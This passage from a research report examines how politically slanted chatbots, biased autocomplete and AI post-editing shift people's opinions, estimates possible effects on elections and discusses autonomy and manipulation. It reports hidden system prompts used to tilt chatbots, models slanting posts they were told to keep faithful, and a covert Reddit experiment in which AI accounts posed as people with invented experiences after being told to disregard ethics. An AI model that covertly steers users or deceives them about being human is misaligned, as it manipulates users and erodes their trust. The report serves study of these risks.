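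In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell, the study's senior author, called the effects modest but said they could compound for people who often use chatbots for facts. The experiment didn't test repeated use. Giving up AI summaries would also have a drawback. In *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), people who read AI summaries of historical events remembered more facts than people who read Wikipedia articles or blog posts by experts.

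Summaries can also reduce a slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI summaries of news articles were less politically biased overall than the articles themselves. When a summary of a neutral article did slant, it usually leaned the same way as the outlet. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9 per cent got a right-leaning summary and 1 per cent a left-leaning one. Among those from left-leaning outlets, 6 per cent got a left-leaning summary and almost none a right-leaning one. Neutral articles on gender and diversity got left-leaning summaries in 14 per cent of cases and right-leaning ones in 3 per cent. The study did not measure how the summaries affected readers.

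### Advice from a partisan chatbot

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested both information and advice. They randomly gave each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The tilt came from hidden text, including instructions on the topic at hand, placed before each message. In a political quiz, the neutral version refused to take a position on 76 per cent of the items, the conservative version on 6 per cent and the liberal version on none. Participants knew only that they would be using AI language models.

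In one task, participants rated their support for two obscure topics before and after learning about them from a chatbot. One was a topic conservatives tend to support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and the other was one liberals tend to support, such as the Lacey Act, a wildlife law from 1900. Participants mostly used the chatbot like a search engine, and 81 per cent of first messages just asked what the topic was.

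Compared with the neutral chatbot, the conservative chatbot made the odds of a more conservative shift on the liberal topics about four times as high in both parties. On the conservative topics, it made them 2.7 times as high among Democrats. The liberal chatbot made the odds of a more liberal shift on the conservative topics 2.3 times as high among Democrats and 2.2 times as high among Republicans.

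The other three comparisons showed no effect. Republicans who used the conservative chatbot did not become more favourable to conservative topics, probably because they already agreed with them. The liberal chatbot did not raise either party's support for liberal topics more than the neutral chatbot did, because the neutral one also raised it. A chatbot that refuses to take sides in a quiz can therefore still change people's opinions. For example, a plain description of a law against illegal wildlife trade may be enough to make people support it.

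In the other task, participants played a city mayor dividing money among four services. They submitted a first budget to the chatbot, discussed its feedback and then decided on a final budget. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose chatbot leaned towards the other party.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
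|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veteran services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All eight changes went in the chatbot's direction, but only four differed clearly from the changes among people who used the neutral chatbot: education in both parties, veteran services among Democrats and public safety among Republicans.

Almost half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion in the budget task, where they had a decision to make, compared with about 6 per cent in the other task. To find out how the slanted versions worked, Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the budget conversations. All three versions used broadly similar persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, but the conservative version repeatedly stressed citizens' safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one stressed equity and vulnerable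 residents. A user would find this emphasis hard to object to, since a mayor should think about all of these.

The experiment used one model, which is now long out of date. It measured opinions immediately after conversations that averaged five messages, so it does not show whether participants would still have wanted the revised budget a week later.

### Moral advice and policy views

Advice can affect political opinions without mentioning politics. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) made two versions of GPT-4o. The duty-based version treated some acts as wrong whatever good they do, and the utilitarian version judged acts by their overall results. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again.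 In half the dilemmas, a harmful act served a greater good, and in the other half the harm brought little benefit. Comparing a person's answers to the two kinds gives separate scores for duty-based and utilitarian thinking.

Each chatbot raised the score for its own principle and left the other score unchanged. Straight after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the duty score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The difference on the duty score had shrunk by about 40 per cent, although Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. The remaining effect was large by the standards of this research, but participants had also had unusually long discussions, averaging 49 exchanges each.

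In the second experiment, 274 Americans judged moral dilemmas, either after discussion with a chatbot or, in the control group, without one, and then answered questions about 11 proposed policies. The duty-based chatbot strengthened duty-based thinking, which in turn lowered people's stated intention to vote for each of the 11 policies and their agreement with 10 of them. The policies included abortion rights, gun restrictions and mandatory vaccination, but also government surveillance and compulsory military service. The chatbot therefore pushed people towards the status quo rather than towards either party. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people who worry most about doing wrong will hesitate to approve something new. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any policy, perhaps because people who agree that results matter can still disagree about what the results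 would be.

The evidence for these policy effects is weaker than the evidence for the changes in moral scores. The effects come from a statistical model that estimates how much the chatbot influenced policy views by changing moral scores. The researchers randomised the chatbot but not the scores, so something else, such as religious belief, could affect both a person's moral score and their view of abortion. An indirect effect also doesn't establish that the groups' policy views differed overall.

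### Chatbots that gave way to their users

Jiang, Guo and colleagues, in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, found that conversation hardly changed people's opinions. They recruited 266 Americans and gave each person one of 50 everyday controversies to discuss. GPT-4o then argued against the participant's side for at least ten minutes. Because the chatbot was arguing a position, the study only partly fits this section, but it is unusual in also tracking the conversation's effect on the model.

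People who only read an opposing statement, and could look things up online, changed their ratings by an average of 0.75 points on a five-point scale. The change was 0.87 points with a standard chatbot and 0.93 with one that had personal information about the user. Neither chatbot changed ratings detectably more than the statement did. The difference between the two chatbots is far smaller than the margin of error, although Jiang and colleagues write that personalisation amplified the shift in people's views.

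The chatbots' stances shifted more than the participants' did, by 1.2 points for the standard chatbot and nearly 1.5 for the personalised one, usually towards neutral. Exchanges in which participants told personal stories were the most likely to change the stance of either the participant or the chatbot. A slant that a deployer writes into a prompt may therefore fade during a long conversation if the user keeps pushing back, but it would not have time to do so in a summary or a one-line answer.

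The null result for people warrants some caution because each group had only about 83 participants in the analysis, compared with thousands in the main persuasion experiments. Jiang and colleagues also measured the size of each change but ignored its direction, so a shift away from the chatbot's position counted the same as a shift toward it.

### Suggested wording

When people use writing tools, they state the opinion themselves and the model only helps them finish the sentence. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch at Cornell University, in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

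Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Mor Naaman and colleagues published a larger test in *Science Advances* in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in two experiments. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised tests in schools. One group wrote unaided. Another saw GPT-3.5 suggestions of about 24 words each that favoured the tests, and could press tab to accept them. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without help.

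On a five-point scale, people who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the unaided group did. That is about 12 per cent of the scale's range, similar to the effect of the most persuasive chatbots in the *Science* study, although the topics and methods differ too much for a close comparison. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the information alone doesn't explain the shift.

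About 30 per cent of the people with the writing tool accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. But they were not a random group, and some may have ignored the suggestions because they already favoured the tests and had plenty to say. The second experiment partly addressed this problem by asking 1,097 people for their views weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking, and the suggestions came from GPT-4. A participant who began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view" might see a suggested ending that called for a ban on constitutional grounds, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Only participants with the tool moved from their earlier positions, and they moved towards the AI's.

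Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the psychological cause, but suggested three possibilities. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or work out what they think by looking at what they wrote. The suggestions may also make one side's arguments come to mind more easily. This last possibility would best explain why people who rejected the suggestions still shifted their opinions.

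*Reactive Writers* (2026) adds some support for it, from interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 AI-assisted writing sessions. Writers often began judging the AI's suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas, then built on the direction a suggestion gave them. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text. Naaman told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts.

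The *Science Advances* experiments measured opinions soon after participants wrote a single essay. Nobody yet knows whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows when someone writes with the same tool every day.

### Edited posts

A writing tool can also affect people who never use it, since they read what others have written with its help. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, and explicitly told them to keep the writer's meaning. Classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the model worked on it. Models from all five families tested shifted the posts in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism.

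Most of the analysis covers posts that stayed on the writer's side of the issue, which users would be more likely to publish, so the bias lies in how strongly a post expresses that position. Google's Gemma 3 12B made posts more favourable on every topic in one dataset except atheism. That dataset included posts about both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so some of the effect may come from a general tendency to make posts sound more positive. That tendency can't explain all of it, because adding a conservative viewpoint to the instructions weakened or even reversed the shift in favour of abortion.

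Models' stated opinions correlated only moderately (0.41) with the slant of their edits. The models spoke favourably of atheism, for example, but shifted posts against it when editing them. Testing only a model's stated opinions would miss this difference.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then calculated what such editing could do to a social network, using a standard model of how opinions spread:

$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda_i\,x_i(0)+(1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,f\big(x_j(t)\big)$$

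Here $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion at time $t$, from 0 to 1, and $\lambda_i$ is how stubbornly they hold to their original view. The weight $W_{ij}$ is how much person $j$ influences them, and $f$ is the change that the AI makes to a post. In the simplest case, $f(x)=mx+(1-m)\nu$, so that each edit moves a post part of the way towards a fixed point $\nu$. If everybody uses the tool, is equally stubborn and has equal influence overall, the final shift in average opinion is the average shift from a single round of editing multiplied by

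$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

Suppose average opinion on a proposal starts at 0.40, and the AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 0.80 ($m=0.9$). One round of editing shifts the average post by 0.04. If people give their original view a weight of 0.3, average opinion eventually rises by about 0.08. With a weight of 0.1, it rises by about 0.19, to 0.59, and the population goes from leaning against the proposal to leaning in favour. The shift grows because people absorb slightly altered opinions and then write new posts, which the AI also alters.

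In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the average initial bias when 60 per cent of users used the tool. The size of the shift depends on how stubborn people are, and on the assumption that readers take an edited post as the writer's real opinion and average it with their own. No human readers took part, so the amplification is a prediction. LinkedIn offered a tool of this kind for more than two years before withdrawing it in 2026.

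Tsirtsis and colleagues also studied X's "Explain this post" button, which asks Grok for background on someone else's post. Using X's published instructions, they had Grok explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts five times each, which produced 1,170 claims. For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of the claims supported the writer's side and 10 per cent opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims supported the writer's side and 4 per cent opposed it. The researchers removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to one that called for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". When they removed that guideline, they could no longer detect a bias in either direction. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and someone checking the instructions for a slant on the subject would not have found one.

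### What people noticed

Many participants in these experiments didn't realise that the AI was slanted. Science News reports that about three-quarters of the people who wrote with the biased autocomplete called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and that most denied it had influenced them. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54 per cent of participants who used a partisan chatbot said it was probably or definitely biased, which is close to what guessing would produce.

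Fisher and colleagues found that people who recognised a chatbot's bias shifted about as much as people who did not. This is only weak evidence that recognising bias doesn't help, because the sample was small and people judged whether the chatbot was biased after talking to it. Someone who had resisted its advice might be more inclined to call it biased, for example.

Knowing about AI or politics did not reliably protect people either. In Fisher and colleagues' study, Democrats who said they knew more than most people about AI changed their views less on the conservative topics, but the evidence for this pattern was weak in the budget task. Aldahoul and colleagues expected chatbots to affect some users less than others, but found no significant difference by interest in politics, news consumption or familiarity with language models in 18 tests. In the experiment on ranked-choice voting, slanted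 information had more effect on people who assumed that machines are objective, but less on people who already trusted AI. These results are hard to reconcile, and attitudes to AI may be too loosely defined to predict who is at risk.

In the second autocomplete experiment, the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in their views. "Nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci had expected a benefit because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. However, a slanted suggestion may contain no false claim for a reader to identify and reject.

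The content of the warning may also matter. Science News compares the experiment's warning to ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes, though Naaman's account suggests that it was more explicit about bias. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* found that a more pointed accusation, that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, did make a persuasive chatbot less effective. Williams-Ceci suspects that a warning may have to appear next to each biased suggestion as the person writes, which would require software that can recognise the bias in real time.

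## How large the influence could be outside experiments

For a chatbot to affect an election, voters have to ask it about politics on their own, enough of the answers have to lean the same way, and some of the change in voters' views has to last until they vote. The US midterm elections of November 2026 produced good figures on how many people ask, but much weaker evidence on how the answers affect votes.

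### How many people ask

Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports from a survey of 5,273 people that 8 per cent of US adults were using chatbots for election information in mid-October. About half of adults use chatbots, so most users were not asking about the election. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), which covers the same survey, reports that among the 8 per cent, 76 per cent looked for candidates' positions, 71 per cent checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40 per cent wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for. People who wanted help deciding therefore made up about 3 per cent of all adults. Use was lower among people over 50 (4 per cent) than among younger adults (11 per cent), and older Americans are more likely to vote.

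Broader questions produce higher figures. In February, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13 per cent of adults used chatbots to get news. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May poll in which 15 per cent of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), about 56 per cent of adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, leaving up to 44 per cent who do so at least occasionally.

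Counting questions would be better than asking people to remember them. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports one such estimate, 650,000 political questions a week, from a study that a Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned. If eight per cent of American adults, about 21 million people, asked all of those questions, each would ask about one every eight months. Either most of them ask very rarely or the estimate is far too low.

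Many more people see AI-written text without going to a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of US adults see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. Most searches have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is an upper limit on the share who see summaries about politics.

### What the answers contained

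Chatbots made many mistakes about the midterms. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, describes a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which leading chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48 per cent. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and that 90 per cent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI sent voters to authoritative election information less than half the time.

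An error about a polling place can cost someone their vote, but it doesn't show that chatbots push voters towards one party. Errors that hurt each side equally tend to cancel out across an electorate, unlike a consistent tilt. Forum AI's 90 per cent figure combines inaccuracy, bias and poor sourcing, so it can't be used to estimate how many answers had a political tilt. A project led by Adam Berinsky and others may eventually provide that estimate. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the researchers thought it too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias, though Berinsky advised voters not to treat AI as a neutral source.

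A chatbot's careful answer can still favour a candidate. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, which declined to tell him how to vote and offered to compare candidates by his own criteria. On immigration, it listed several positions of the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito, but few of her challenger's, because the challenger had published less detail. This was better than guessing at the challenger's views, but a chatbot that always relies on published positions will give fuller answers about incumbents, who have longer records.

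### What shrinks the effect

Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, argues that AI will not significantly shape election results in the near future. The largest experiments paid people to talk with a model, whereas political messages normally have to compete for attention. People are also sceptical of political messages and find reasons to discount what they don't want to believe. This is a strong argument against expecting much from a campaign's chatbot, which voters have to choose to talk with, but a weaker one for a general chatbot that people already use for other things. Johnson, for example, was using ChatGPT for meal planning and job hunting before he asked it about the Senate.

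In a study in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues tried to account for the problem of attention in their estimates. According to *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026), they first assigned 5,150 people to one of four groups. One group watched an unrelated video, and another watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for an immigration policy. The other two talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which posed as a human in one group and identified itself as an AI in the other. The teacher and both versions of the chatbot changed opinions by similar amounts, both immediately and five weeks later. A second experiment on three other issues found either no consistent difference or a slight advantage for the human.

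In the researchers' simulations, persuading a voter cost an estimated $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. Traditional methods could still reach more people, because it is hard to get many voters to talk with a political chatbot. The model in these experiments is now old, and three of the researchers later found that newer chatbots were more persuasive than a short advocacy video. Better models may therefore have increased chatbots' cost advantage, but a more persuasive chatbot doesn't make voters more willing to start a conversation.

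In 2026, some campaigns tried to get around this by texting voters first. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes systems that work from campaign-approved material, hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about. Some also try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used one despite being "personally pretty against AI". NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that companies train the bots to sound like the candidates, and that campaigns use voters' replies to help shape later messages. Texting is a cheap way to reach voters, but they can ignore a text as easily as an advertisement.

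Distrust of the chatbot also makes it less persuasive. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which argued for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some saw a blank screen, and others read that AI models can be biased, without being told in which direction. Two other groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and one of these groups also saw a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

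| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the false belief (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Biased towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with Altman's photograph | 0.86 | 28% |

The true loss from the strongest message could be from 16 to 40 per cent. Among people who had firmly held the false belief, 34 per cent abandoned it when they saw no message and 22 per cent when they saw the strongest one. The warned participants wrote and argued more, and were less willing afterwards to use AI again for this purpose. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

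Most of the effect remained although participants read this pointed accusation just before the conversation. A vaguely remembered news story about "woke AI" would probably reduce persuasion less. But voters who distrust a chatbot can stop using it or switch to one with politics closer to their own, which participants in the experiment could not do.

Voters also often have firm opinions already, which probably helps explain why the chatbots that argued for a candidate moved Americans less than Canadians or Poles. Voters hear other arguments too, and a campaign's opponents can reply to its messages. Participants in most persuasion experiments never see such replies.

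The change in opinion also fades. In the follow-ups described earlier, about 40 per cent of one chatbot's effect remained after a month, and in a different study about 15 per cent remained after five to ten months. This fading matters a lot if the conversation takes place months before an election, but much less if someone goes through a ballot with ChatGPT the night before voting.

### A covert experiment on Reddit

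The clearest example of persuasive AI outside a laboratory came from a serious breach of research ethics. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, without telling the forum's users. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the accounts' comments, which moderators later released with Reddit's permission.

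The Zurich researchers used methods much like those in the *Science* experiments. They fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o on old comments that had changed a poster's mind. For each post, the system generated sixteen candidate replies, a language model compared them, and the winning reply was posted after a random delay. For personalised replies, other models guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

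Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 per cent of the comments claimed a first-person identity, such as a profession or an experience. About 65 per cent claimed authority from personal experience, which no language model has, and 75 per cent cited outside sources. While 93 per cent disagreed with the poster or corrected them, 73 per cent also conceded something. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the accounts relied on claims of authority far more than human commenters do. This comparison is less certain than the counts because the human figures come from other studies of the forum, not from the same threads.

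Nobody had agreed to take part, to let software profile them, or to argue with accounts that claimed made-up traumas. The researchers had told at least some of the AI agents to disregard ethical implications. The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the lead researcher received a formal warning. According to Jaidka and Ahmed's own timeline, the experiment had finished before anyone objected, although they describe it as halted after a backlash.

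The archive contains little evidence about persuasion. Users on the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and the AI accounts reportedly received between 6 and 12 each. Without a control group, these awards can't be used to estimate how persuasive the accounts were, and people who post there have asked others to challenge their views. In Chen, Kalla and colleagues' experiment, Claude persuaded people equally well when it identified itself, which suggests that hiding the AI did not make its arguments stronger. But concealment gave the Zurich accounts access to a forum that prohibits undisclosed automation.

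### What could enlarge the effect

Laboratory participants usually have one conversation, but roughly a quarter of US adults use chatbots every day, according to States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026). Suppose one conversation shifts someone by 3 points and 40 per cent of the shift remains a month later. After a single conversation, 1.2 points remain. If the person has a similar conversation every month, the amount left just before the next one approaches

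$$3 \times (0.4 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^3 + \dots) = 3 \times \frac{0.4}{1-0.4} = 2 \text{ points}$$

By the same calculation, more frequent conversations would have a larger total effect. But the calculation assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is unlikely once someone has heard the main arguments.

Trust may matter more than repetition. Hain, a voter interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), didn't have time for his usual research, so he used a chatbot instead and said he respected "its intelligence, I guess". In a poll described by Anchor Change, 43 per cent of voters who had used or might use AI for political information said they would use it to check facts. This weakens Simon's point about competing messages, because voters who ask a chatbot which of two campaigns is telling the truth are relying on it to judge between those messages.

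People's trust in chatbots is limited, though. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57 per cent of Americans who get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. Verasight found that 63 per cent of adults were not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. But people who would never ask a chatbot to recommend a candidate may still accept its slanted description of one.

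The main difference between a chatbot and a political campaign is that a chatbot's provider can reach every user by editing the system prompt. A campaign has to pay for each advertisement and expects its rival to answer, whereas no opponent takes part in a chatbot conversation. The effect could be largest in minor races, where people have weaker opinions and hear fewer competing arguments. NPR found voters using chatbots for such races, which get little news coverage.

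### An illustrative estimate

A rough calculation shows how these factors combine. The inputs are assumptions, chosen to be plausible, and the result is not a forecast. The number of votes that move is

$$V = N \times u \times e \times s \times p$$

where $N$ is the number of voters, $u$ is the share who use a chatbot politically, $e$ is the share of those users who get answers tilted towards one side, $s$ is the shift in support among them, and $p$ is the share of that shift that lasts until the vote.

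If 20 per cent of a million voters use a chatbot for politics, and 30 per cent of those users get tilted answers, the tilt reaches 60,000 people. A 3-point shift would change the choice of 1,800 of them, and if 40 per cent of that shift lasts, 720 votes would change, or 0.07 per cent of the total. If all 200,000 users got tilted answers by default, 2,400 votes would change, or 0.24 per cent. In a two-candidate race, each vote that switches sides changes the margin by two, so the margin would change by 1,440 votes in the first case and 4,800 in the second.

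The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the number of votes that move.

| Assumption changed | 30% of users get tilted answers | Tilt is the default for all users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 2,400 |
| 8% of voters use chatbots politically | 288 | 960 |
| 44% do | 1,584 | 5,280 |
| 15% of the shift lasts | 270 | 900 |
| All of it lasts, because users ask just before voting | 1,800 | 6,000 |
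| Suspicion of bias makes the shift 28% smaller | 518 | 1,728 |

Combining the three least favourable changes lowers the totals to about 78 and 259. Most elections have margins far larger than any of these figures, but in 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million.

A campaign using conventional methods would spend $240,000 to move 2,400 votes at $100 each. That isn't a large sum in American politics, so a provider that tilted its model's default answers would gain no more than a modest advertising budget can buy in an electorate of this size. But the provider could do the same in every district at once without reporting any spending.

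The 3-point shift is the least certain of the inputs. Many experiments measure movement on a 100-point rating scale, and someone whose rating of a candidate rises from 20 to 23 will still vote for the other one. The calculation could therefore greatly overstate the number of changed votes. The formula also assumes that all the tilted answers favour the same side. Sycophantic answers, which push left-wing and right-wing users in opposite directions, could leave the vote totals unchanged.

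Search summaries could matter even if each has a tiny effect. If 77 per cent of voters saw slanted political summaries, their support shifted by half a point, and 40 per cent of that shift lasted, 1,540 votes in every million would change. The half-point is a guess, since nobody has measured how such summaries affect votes.

### What no study has measured

No published study appears to have measured how a politically slanted commercial chatbot that people chose to use affected votes in a real election. There also appears to be no published study that followed users for months to see whether the effects of repeated exposure to the same slant add up, or that established what share of real users' political questions get answers that favour one side.

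The closest studies gave voters chatbots designed to inform them. In *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, Californians answered questions about the state's November 2024 ballot initiatives using either a chatbot that drew on the official voter guide or a traditional digital guide. The chatbot improved their answers to in-depth questions. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a similar test with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used an AI voter guide chose candidates who better matched their own policy preferences than those who used their usual sources did. This suggests that a chatbot can affect whom people choose during a real campaign, and a slanted guide might do so as well. But these participants were also volunteers in a study, and choosing candidates who better match their preferences is different from moving towards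 one party.

Outside researchers can't easily fill this gap, because ballots are secret and only the provider knows which users received which answers. A provider could give different defaults to similar districts and compare the official results, but that would repeat the Zurich researchers' offence of experimenting on people without their consent, this time on an entire electorate. A more acceptable test would recruit volunteers months before an election, tell them that their chatbot might have a political slant, and ask them afterwards how they voted. The warning would probably make them more suspicious than ordinary users, so the test would be more likely to understate the effect than exaggerate it.

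## The threat to individual autonomy

A chatbot that shifts too few votes to change an election may still wrong the people whose opinions it shifts. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To be autonomous in politics, people must form their political beliefs by their own reflection.
2. Hidden steering that serves somebody else's aims bypasses or corrupts that reflection.
3. Post-optimisation allows providers and deployers to steer users in this way.
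4. Post-optimisation therefore threatens users' autonomy.

The conclusion is about a risk, so someone can accept it and still believe that most chatbot users make up their own minds. People mostly disagree about the second premise, which depends on what counts as manipulation and whether manipulation always reduces autonomy.

### What autonomy requires

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, divide autonomy into two conditions. Competency means being able to think through a choice, form an intention and act on it. Authenticity means that a person would endorse her values, aims and reasons as her own after critical reflection. For example, a voter who opposes a new charge for driving into the city centre is competent if she can weigh the arguments for and against it, and her view is authentic if she would stand by her reasons after thinking about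 how she came to hold them.

Most people pick up many of their political views from parents, friends and parties rather than through deliberate reflection. If autonomy required such reflection on every belief, people would have little autonomy for chatbots to threaten. Susser and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring only that people be able, in principle, to examine and endorse their motives. People can draw on emotion and experience as well as argument when they do so. This makes the first premise plausible, but it also makes violations hard to detect, because nobody can observe what a person would have endorsed.

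The autocomplete experiment described earlier illustrates the difficulty. Telling people afterwards that the tool was biased did not reduce the shift in their views. The experiment doesn't show whether they had considered the tool's arguments and accepted them, which would leave their autonomy intact, or could no longer separate the tool's view from their own, which is the loss of autonomy that the argument predicts.

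Authenticity is also only one way of understanding autonomy. *Autonomy and Algorithms* (Rydenfelt, Lehtiniemi and colleagues, 2025) identifies three approaches, based on freedom of choice, authenticity and responsiveness. The argument looks weakest if autonomy is just freedom of choice, since a slanted answer doesn't remove any candidate from the ballot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), the philosopher Sarah Buss similarly argues that manipulators don't take away their targets' ability to choose, because they usually rely on those targets to make a choice.

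A defender of the argument can reply that false information stops people from achieving aims they have freely chosen. Suppose the voter wants faster buses, and a chatbot wrongly tells her that the charge would slow them down. She then freely votes against the charge, even though it would help her get what she wants.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Rational persuasion and coercion are open, since people usually know when somebody is arguing with them or threatening them. On this account, manipulation harms the process of deciding even when the outcome is good. A chatbot that secretly steered people towards the policies that suited them best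 would still leave them unable to explain their own choices.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that secrecy is a poor test of manipulation. House buyers may know that an estate agent has baked cookies to make a house smell homely, and the trick can still work on them. Many hidden influences are also harmless, such as the mental shortcuts that people use all day without noticing. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if exposing an influence were enough to stop it being manipulation, victims would be partly responsible for preventing manipulation, because they would have to learn to spot it.

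According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. On this account, manipulation doesn't have to be secret. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if a person dwells on something that matters less to the decision than what she is ignoring. In 2020 Noggle revised the account, mainly to cover pressure such as nagging, which can make people act against their own better judgement. Acting that way is also a mistake. It remains unsettled whose standards apply, because a sincere campaigner may spread a false belief while thinking it true.

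*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) proposes a stricter standard for AI than for people. The usual definition of deception requires an intention to mislead, but philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions, and a campaign's model could text false claims to voters without anyone on the staff knowing. People also tolerate mild deception from one another, such as a car advertisement that mentions one safety award but not the better one a rival won. They have learned to expect it, and nobody is enough cleverer than everyone else to do much harm with it. Tarsney doubts that either safeguard will hold against systems that can write personal messages to millions of people or that users come to trust completely.

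Tarsney's standard therefore ignores intentions and looks at effects. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", and manipulative if it does the same to a choice. Conditions are semi-ideal if somebody has shown her all the relevant information that is publicly available and she has had enough time to think. For a yes-or-no question, let $p$ be the probability she gives to "yes" before reading an answer, $p'$ the probability afterwards, and $q$ the one she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. The answer is deceptive if it tends to produce

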